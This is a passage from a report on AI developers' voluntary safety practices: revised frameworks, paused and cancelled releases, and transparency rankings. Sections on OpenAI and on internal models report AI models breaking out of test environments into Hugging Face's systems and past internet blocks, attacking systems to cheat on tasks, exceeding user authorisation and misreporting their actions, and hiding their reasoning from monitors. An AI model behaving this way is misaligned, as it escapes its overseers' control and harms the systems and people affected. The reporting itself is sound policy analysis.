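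xAI replied that the model was meant for coding, so the limit did not apply. There is something in this, since programmers rarely ask an assistant the kind of question that MASK contains. But a coding agent does more on its own than a chatbot, so Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control of it is greater. If xAI had intended an exception, it could also have written one down. The sentence that set the limit still had none in the December 2025 version.

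xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. In June 2026 the company replaced the number with a general promise to judge whether each risk was acceptable, and published no explanation. Within a year of setting the limit, xAI had exceeded it, come within a point of it and deleted it.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated High for hacking ability. Critics read the company's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for any model with that rating. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. But it also said it had no robust way to measure such autonomy, so even under its own reading it could not reliably tell when the safeguards were required. No outside body had the authority to settle the dispute before OpenAI released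 the model.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy made an unusually clear promise to pause training or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to build stronger models outran its ability to apply the safeguards they needed. Anthropic began to soften this promise in October 2024 with version 2.0. If it could not apply the ASL-3 safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy could approve faster or simpler measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

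Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the narrower promise to pause training for lack of security. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

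Another reason Anthropic gave was that its thresholds had turned out to be much harder to judge than it expected, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. It also said that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the next levels. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

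The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic promises delay only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It also agreed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use. It will also publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and grade its own progress, but it does not treat the goals as binding.

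Karnofsky led the rewrite and had spent about a year arguing for it. By his account, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People in the company generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. He saw no plausible way to have that protection in place in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

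Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged Anthropic, with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments, but he is not a neutral witness.

His account points to a flaw in any framework whose author also runs the tests. The author has more reason to avoid finding a bad result when the penalty for one is heavier. Anthropic responded by reducing the penalty. It could also let an outside party decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it has moved only slightly in that direction. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only under narrow conditions.

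Karnofsky also credits the old policy with helping to make Anthropic's models resistant to jailbreaks on biological weapons. This took work from product engineers, customer staff and partner companies, all of whom had other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without a public standard to meet. He thinks the standard worked because it was ambitious but achievable, whereas the next ones were out of reach.

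Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely saw the revision as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic can reply that its policy always allowed for revision and included an exception for reckless competitors. Karnofsky accepts, though, that the company is responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled being told by Anthropic employees, in almost every conversation on the subject, to hold the company to the policy as an explicit commitment.

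Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They still worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return.

Six weeks later Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and stated the new rule plainly in its change log. Meta still requires strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. It's unclear whether Anthropic's example influenced the change.

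### Changes that companies did not announce

Meta was unusually open about that change. In a study published in September 2026, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much a reader would learn about a revision from the developer's own account of it, such as a change log or blog post. The study compares twelve pairs of successive versions from seven developers and covers 710 instances of a commitment, meaning any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however loosely.

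Zhu first matched each commitment in the older version with its counterpart in the newer one. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Rewording did not count. Zhu then sorted the material changes into those that the company's account announced (A), those that it announced only partly (P) and those that it left out (S, for silent). A partial announcement might mention that safeguards had changed without making clear whether they had become stricter. If M is the total, so that M = A + P + S, the silent revision rate has two forms:

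Strict rate = (S + P) / M

Lenient rate = S / M

Eight of the twelve pairs came with a published account. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 140 were announced, 134 were partly announced and 118 were silent. The strict rate, which counts both partly announced and silent changes, is 64% (252/392), and the lenient rate, which counts only silent ones, is 30% (118/392). The other four pairs were all xAI's and have no rate, because xAI published no account of any of them.

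| Revision | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) | Existing commitments changed: share weakened, removed or moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
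| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | – | – | 65% |

Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI's beta framework had committed the company to keep enabling outside research and government access. Version 2 kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not list this change among the twelve items in its change log. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as AI progress at twice its recent rate. It removed that figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Microsoft lengthened the interval between reviews of its framework from six months to twelve, and described this in its log as "adjusting" how often it conducted them.

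Companies sometimes changed the text of their frameworks without changing the version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with one that no longer covered models that matched but did not exceed the most capable ones available.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to about 48% of all material changes. Zhu counted a change as weakening if it made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% figure falls to 70%.

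On the strict reading, which counts vague disclosure as silence, companies were silent about 70% of the commitments they weakened and 52% of those they strengthened. On the lenient reading, which counts only complete omission, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about equally likely to omit either kind of change, but more likely to be vague when they weakened a commitment.

The line between vague and clear is also where the study is least reliable. A version of Claude did the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude did the checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no second person coded anything independently. On whether a company had announced a change, two further Claude models agreed with Zhu's codes at about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. When Zhu re-examined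 the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate barely moved. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies in the study.)

The strict figure and the general direction are therefore more reliable than the lenient figure. The individual examples are the most reliable, because Zhu published both versions of each text and anyone can compare them.

Anthropic's marked-up comparisons are a simple remedy. The company has published them for five revisions. In the one that Zhu traced, the mark-up showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two unclear or unmentioned. But the company published no mark-up for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

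### Learning or retreat

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety frameworks "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate rules that reduced returns. Karnofsky sees revision as ordinary learning. He regarded the first policy as a draft, and he complains that people treat any loosening as dishonourable without asking whether the old rule did any good.

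*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a retreat could happen without anybody intending one. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen damage to its seals on earlier flights. Each safe landing made the next approval easier, until those who wanted to wait had to prove that a launch was dangerous. Barkett and colleagues see the same commercial pressure and self-certification at AI developers. They argue by analogy with three famous disasters, and they accept that such cases can't show how often drift ends in failure. The argument does explain why Karnofsky's sincerity, which there is no particular reason to doubt, doesn't rule out such a retreat.

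The timing of a revision is better evidence than its author's motives. If companies were learning from experience, they would mostly change rules they had tried. Anthropic tried the ASL-3 rules, found them burdensome but feasible, and kept them. It removed the rules for the next level before trying them, at a time when its leaders expected to reach that level soon. Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment would have sent other companies a worse signal, and he may well be right. But the early removal also means that nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept its promise. xAI's case is simpler because the company broke its rule, later dropped it and gave no reason.

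OpenAI's most recent changes fit the learning account better. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and another, Astra, seemed close to the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then made close monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which requires about 20% more computing.

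On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) that a model had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking, a step Karnofsky had found very hard at Anthropic. The declaration obliged OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards before release. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it.

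Even here, some caution is warranted. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company denies. OpenAI tightened its rules only after a model had escaped.

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe a policy like this would lead any frontier company to pause or slow down significantly on its own. Six months later OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, partly because Astra had come close to a threshold in the company's framework. That is much less than the pause Anthropic once promised, but more than Hermle and Leicht's prediction would suggest.

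## Delayed, restricted and cancelled releases

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would mass-produce spam and false news. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Holding back a model that is ready, or nearly ready, is probably the costliest voluntary practice, because the developer has already paid for most of the training and the model loses value during the delay. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's newest flagship for only about eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, so a two-month delay could use up most of a model's commercial life.

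In a staged release like GPT-2's, a developer first releases weaker versions or limits access to a few users, watches what happens, and then widens access. It can also restrict a model to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, and still charge them. Pausing training delays every model that depends on that work, though customers may not notice for months. A developer that cancels a release can still use the model internally and apply what it learned to the next one.

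### The nine weeks between Mythos and Fable

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group it had assembled to find and repair flaws in important software. Its members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to the AI vendor WaveSpeed. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) accepted that argument in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

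Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, so restricting it cost Anthropic sales to programmers and scientists as well as sales of a hacking tool. The model scored 97.6% on a mathematics olympiad, compared with 42.3% for the company's previous frontier model. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*.

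On 9 June, nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 passes queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Anthropic set these safeguards cautiously so that it could release Fable 5 quickly, and they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A small group of vetted defenders got Mythos 5, the less restricted version.

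The US government was working with Anthropic on Glasswing by June, but there is no public evidence that it asked for the April restriction. OpenAI's strongest public model that spring was GPT-5.5, and it is unclear how close that model came to Mythos Preview at finding flaws.

Some people suspected a publicity stunt. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit thread in which commenters recalled GPT-2, and quotes a skeptic who wondered whether the model was cost-effective for anything besides finding flaws. Anthropic began selling a similar model nine weeks later, which is some evidence against the doubt about cost but doesn't rule out publicity as a motive.

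### OpenAI slows Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release of Astra because the model might have crossed the company's highest threshold for hacking. It had already restricted its own research after the Hugging Face breach, when it halted any work in its research clusters in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and then let projects resume one at a time. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also said it would not bill customers for its extra monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

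The largest training run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the company said it was slowing down. The original launch date was never clear, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay. Even then, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

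Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59%. But OpenAI credits several long-running projects for Astra's better behaviour, so these results don't show what the extra weeks achieved.

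OpenAI's rivals did not wait. Days before OpenAI described its training pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue at full speed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) noted that Anthropic, Google and Meta announced updates to their leading models the week Astra came out.

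### A second pause and a cancelled flagship

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models got past the internet restrictions in its training environment. OpenAI's argument that the training was safe had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, according to a statement quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped that training run, then decided to pause training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models.

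Work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider pause was probably a little shorter, since OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run. OpenAI abandoned that run and planned a new one. In October it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

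The pause interrupted research but not sales, and OpenAI launched two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, at about the same time. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This was a larger commercial sacrifice than the pause. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

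Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One test measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2, on 17 November. Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on the exact date planned for October. In the meantime, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which replaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of one widely used ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

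Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, called it "great news" that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short. But in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he also asked for independent oversight and a way to determine how companies make these decisions. His request looked more pressing in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 even though it was more likely to leave out known obstacles. That tendency resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, and it is hard for outsiders to tell why one model met the standard for release and the other did not.

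No government is publicly known to have asked for the September pause or the cancellation. But the Senate was already investigating the Hugging Face breach, and Australia had recently disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got past restrictions on a government website.

In November OpenAI also limited a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to security customers it had approved. It probably lost little revenue by doing so, because those customers were the most likely buyers anyway. Such restrictions can last indefinitely, since the developer still earns money from the model. Anthropic had been selling its Mythos models in much the same way. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 to the public within a week. It is not known whether any government had asked for the limit on GPT-6 Cyber.

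### Norm, self-interest or state pressure

Restricting hacking abilities to vetted users is the closest to a norm among developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both do it for much the same reason, but two firms are too few to show that the whole industry expects it.

Pausing looks much less like a norm. Axios described OpenAI as having blinked first, and Anthropic was willing to say publicly that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI says it will advocate common international approaches for deciding when to slow or stop development, which suggests that developers don't have them yet. Barez's praise also implies that the cancellation was more than he had come to expect.

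Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found the debate over the cancellation strange. He said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a vehicle knowing that its brakes sometimes fail.

OpenAI had selfish reasons to cancel GPT-6.1. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was supposed to improve most at handling tasks without human help. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a poor product for that purpose, and customers might sue over the damage. Self-interest is therefore enough to explain the cancellation, although concern for safety would have led to the same decision.

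Self-interest explains OpenAI's two pauses nearly as well. Further breaches like the one at Hugging Face could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which could have pushed OpenAI either toward pausing or away from it, because investors dislike both scandals and delays.

The Mythos restriction is harder to explain this way. The model worked, customers would have paid for it, and most victims of any misuse would have had no connection to Anthropic. Anthropic had a reputation for caution to protect and gained publicity from the restriction, but it could presumably have earned much more by selling the model.

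State pressure is a weak explanation for Anthropic's decision in April but a stronger one for OpenAI's in August. By then the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If that is accurate, nobody ordered the delay. But OpenAI had good reason to expect officials to object if it released a powerful hacking model without restrictions.

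Either self-interest or state pressure could therefore explain the August and September pauses. The August pause is harder to explain because OpenAI also had its own published framework to follow. The restriction on GPT-6 Cyber doesn't favor any of the explanations, because it required so little sacrifice that almost any motive would have been enough.

A better test of voluntary restraint would be whether a developer holds back a reliable, profitable model that endangers only third parties, when no government is watching and a rival is selling something comparable. Mythos Preview met most of these conditions, but it isn't clear that any rival was selling a comparable model. None of the 2026 cases shows that a developer will hold back a good product for long while competitors sell an equivalent.

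### Models that stay inside the company

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said these models are far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some think the problem can be fixed.

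Mills gives two technical reasons for their concern. More capable models get better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting round safeguards. The most advanced models have also hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or written a misleading version of it. The reporting doesn't show how common these fears are among either company's staff, although two dozen sources is a lot for a news story.

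OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson gave the example that Anthropic had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security.

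Anthropic is right that internal models remain dangerous. If a company withholds a model, the public can't misuse it, but employees still run it, often with access to code and computers that no customer would get. Someone can still try to steal the weights. The model can also do damage by itself, as OpenAI's unreleased model did at Hugging Face. OpenAI has since deactivated that model, according to Fortune (2026).

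Tests don't catch every problem before staff start using a model. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks because it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI later restored limited access with better monitoring, but monitoring is useful only if somebody can act on the alerts. During the September incident, software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours before somebody stopped it manually.

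Outsiders also learn less about a model that its developer keeps internal. Customers can't use it and so can't report its faults, and the developer usually publishes no system card for it. Anthropic's 244-page system card for Mythos Preview was the company's first for a model it had not made commercially available, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

A developer that withholds a model from the public still keeps many of its benefits. It can use the model for its own research, including in mathematics, and could sell products built on it without offering the model itself. If it also uses the model to develop the next one, that benefit offsets some of the lost sales, and withholding the model is weaker evidence of restraint than pausing training.

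## Which firms adopted the practices and which did not

Most of the evidence about voluntary practices comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, partly because they publish the most. Three groups of researchers have compared a wider range of firms, but their rankings differ, mainly because they counted different things. IBM came first in one comparison, with 95 points out of 100, and seventh in another, with 53%. IBM also signed the Seoul commitments, but Zhu found no published safety framework from it.

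### Thirty points for eight promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang of Brown University and three co-authors scored the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

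OpenAI came first with 25 points, or 83.3%.

| Commitment | Points available | OpenAI's points | What OpenAI missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | – |
| Information sharing | 4 | 4 | – |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 2 | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Outside reports of flaws | 2 | 2 | – |
| Labelling | 4 | 4 | – |
| Public reports | 7 | 5 | The model's limitations and its appropriate uses |
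| Research on social risks | 4 | 3 | Empowering its trust and safety teams |
| Social benefit | 3 | 2 | Helping citizens understand the technology |

Every indicator counts equally, so public reports are worth seven points and outside reports of flaws only two. A company with no bounty programme could still score 93%. Because the scoring is yes-or-no, a broad programme and a narrow one also earn the same point. OpenAI received both bounty points, although its bounty at the time excluded problems with its models.

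Some companies earned points for practices that hardly applied to them. Eight of the sixteen made no image or sound generators, and they received all four labelling points because they had nothing to label. Palantir scored only 11 points, including these four and one for belonging to a government consortium that all sixteen companies had joined. Apple, which does make such generators, got no labelling points and came last with a total of four. It had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

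The published article gives the average as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, while the abstract on the publisher's website gives 52%. Adobe's score may explain part of the difference. The article lists it as 36.7%, but the article's group averages are correct only if it was 50%. By any of these figures, the average signatory had shown publicly that it was doing about half of what it promised.

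The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Forum membership may not explain the gap, because Amazon and Meta had joined only seven months before the cut-off, and the members are large model developers, for whom the White House wrote most of the commitments. A commitment to protect model weights, for example, has little relevance to a company that trains hardly any models. The first seven signatories also scored higher than the eight that followed in September 2023 (69% compared with 45%). Inflection AI, the only one of the seven outside the Forum, scored 36.7%.

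Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company with a low score may have done more than it disclosed. Earning a point also doesn't prove that a company behaved well overall. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### One hundred questions about openness

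Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have asked AI companies about their training data, energy use and costs, which the White House did not ask about. Their index covers companies that make foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. The first edition scored ten developers on 100 questions, such as whether they disclose what they pay the people who prepare their data, and the average was 37. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same questions, and the average rose to 58. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covered 13 developers, and the average fell to just over 40.

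Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that result. Its headline is probably right, but the averages alone don't fully support it. In 2023 the researchers collected information that companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. These new disclosures account for much of the rise in the average between the two years.

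For the 2025 test, the researchers kept only nine of the old questions unchanged, adapted others and added 55 new ones. They also raised the standard for some questions. A developer could once earn a point by describing in general terms what its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The sample also changed, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Judging by the group averages that Wan and colleagues report, these four averaged about 22 and the other nine about 49. Without the newcomers, the fall in the average score would have been roughly half as large.

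Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing particular facts. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy its training used and how much carbon it emitted, but in 2025 it did not. Companies also became less willing to submit reports. Fourteen did so in 2024, but only seven of the 23 that the researchers contacted did in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

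The researchers compiled reports for six companies that had not submitted one, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. All 13 companies could then dispute their scores, which rose by almost ten points on average, so a company's total partly reflects how much effort it put into answering. Anthropic, however, submitted no report and still earned nearly every point that OpenAI did, as well as some that OpenAI did not.

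The table shows the percentage of points that eleven of the developers earned in five areas.

| Developer | Data sources | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Writer | 58 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 86 |
| AI21 Labs | 92 | 22 | 60 | 60 | 71 |
| Anthropic | 25 | 0 | 60 | 80 | 57 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 60 | 80 | 71 |
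| Google | 33 | 11 | 20 | 40 | 43 |
| Meta | 33 | 22 | 20 | 0 | 29 |
| DeepSeek | 17 | 44 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 17 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 43 |
| xAI | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a good deal about risks and safeguards but almost nothing about what went into their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data, and that companies treat their computing power as a competitive advantage. They add that these pressures don't fully explain the secrecy, since IBM earned every point for data and computing while Mistral earned none. But IBM probably had less to lose by disclosing. It put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, and rivals have little reason to study how such a cheap model was made.

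### A panel's grades

Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute publishes an index in which it tries to judge companies' conduct as well as their disclosures. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas up to 3 June. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they liked. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A, averaged them for each area, and then averaged the areas.

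| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Has published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D | No |
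| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | No |

(The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, and 2.28 is only just short of one.)

The overall grade is a poor guide to which practices a company has adopted. Z.ai finished above xAI, yet xAI did at least as well in all three areas shown here. Z.ai scored higher in only one of the six areas, current harms, where reviewers criticised xAI because people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images, including of minors. That misuse justifies a lower grade, but it has little to do with whether xAI publishes a framework or tests for dangerous abilities.

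Some indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities. A company gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A careful developer could refuse to endorse that statement on policy grounds. The institute also grades existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in that area, which lowered every company's average.

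The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the seven disagreed. The order of the companies is probably more reliable than the letter grades. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also took the top three places in the White House study, though in a different order. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three groups of researchers relied heavily on the companies' own documents, and two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, worked on both the White House study and the transparency index.

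### Business customers, size and open weights

Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored highest on average for transparency. In the 2025 index, AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer averaged about 68, while the other nine companies averaged about 28. Corporate buyers may want to know where a model's data came from before relying on it, much as they wanted protection from copyright claims. However, Amazon scored only 39, and one company that refused to take part argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses.

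Companies that depend on business customers did much less well on the White House commitments. IBM scored 53%, Salesforce 50% and Cohere 43%, well behind OpenAI and Google, which have huge numbers of consumers. Business customers seem to encourage openness about the products they buy, but they have less reason to ask about red-teaming for weapons risks, and the companies that depend on them showed less evidence of doing it.

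Whether larger companies did more also depended on the practice. Large developers led on the White House commitments and in the institute's grades, where much of the credit goes to practices that need staff, such as outside testing. Publishing a list of data sources takes far fewer people, and two fairly small companies, AI21 Labs and Writer, did more of it than Google or OpenAI. The five Forum members in the transparency index all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

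Open-weight developers scored higher on transparency in the 2025 index, mostly because of IBM. The five open-weight developers averaged about 50, against about 35 for the eight that kept their weights closed, but without IBM the open-weight average falls to about 39. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models have far more influence, averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, so anyone can download and test these models but still has to guess what they were trained on.

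Alibaba and DeepSeek haven't published safety frameworks either, even though they can't recall their open-weight models after release. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), a report from December, found that open-weight models behaved worst when they worked as agents. One would expect this if their developers tested less. But the tracker measured how models behave, and a developer can follow every practice and still release a model that behaves badly.

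### Companies that build agents on other firms' models

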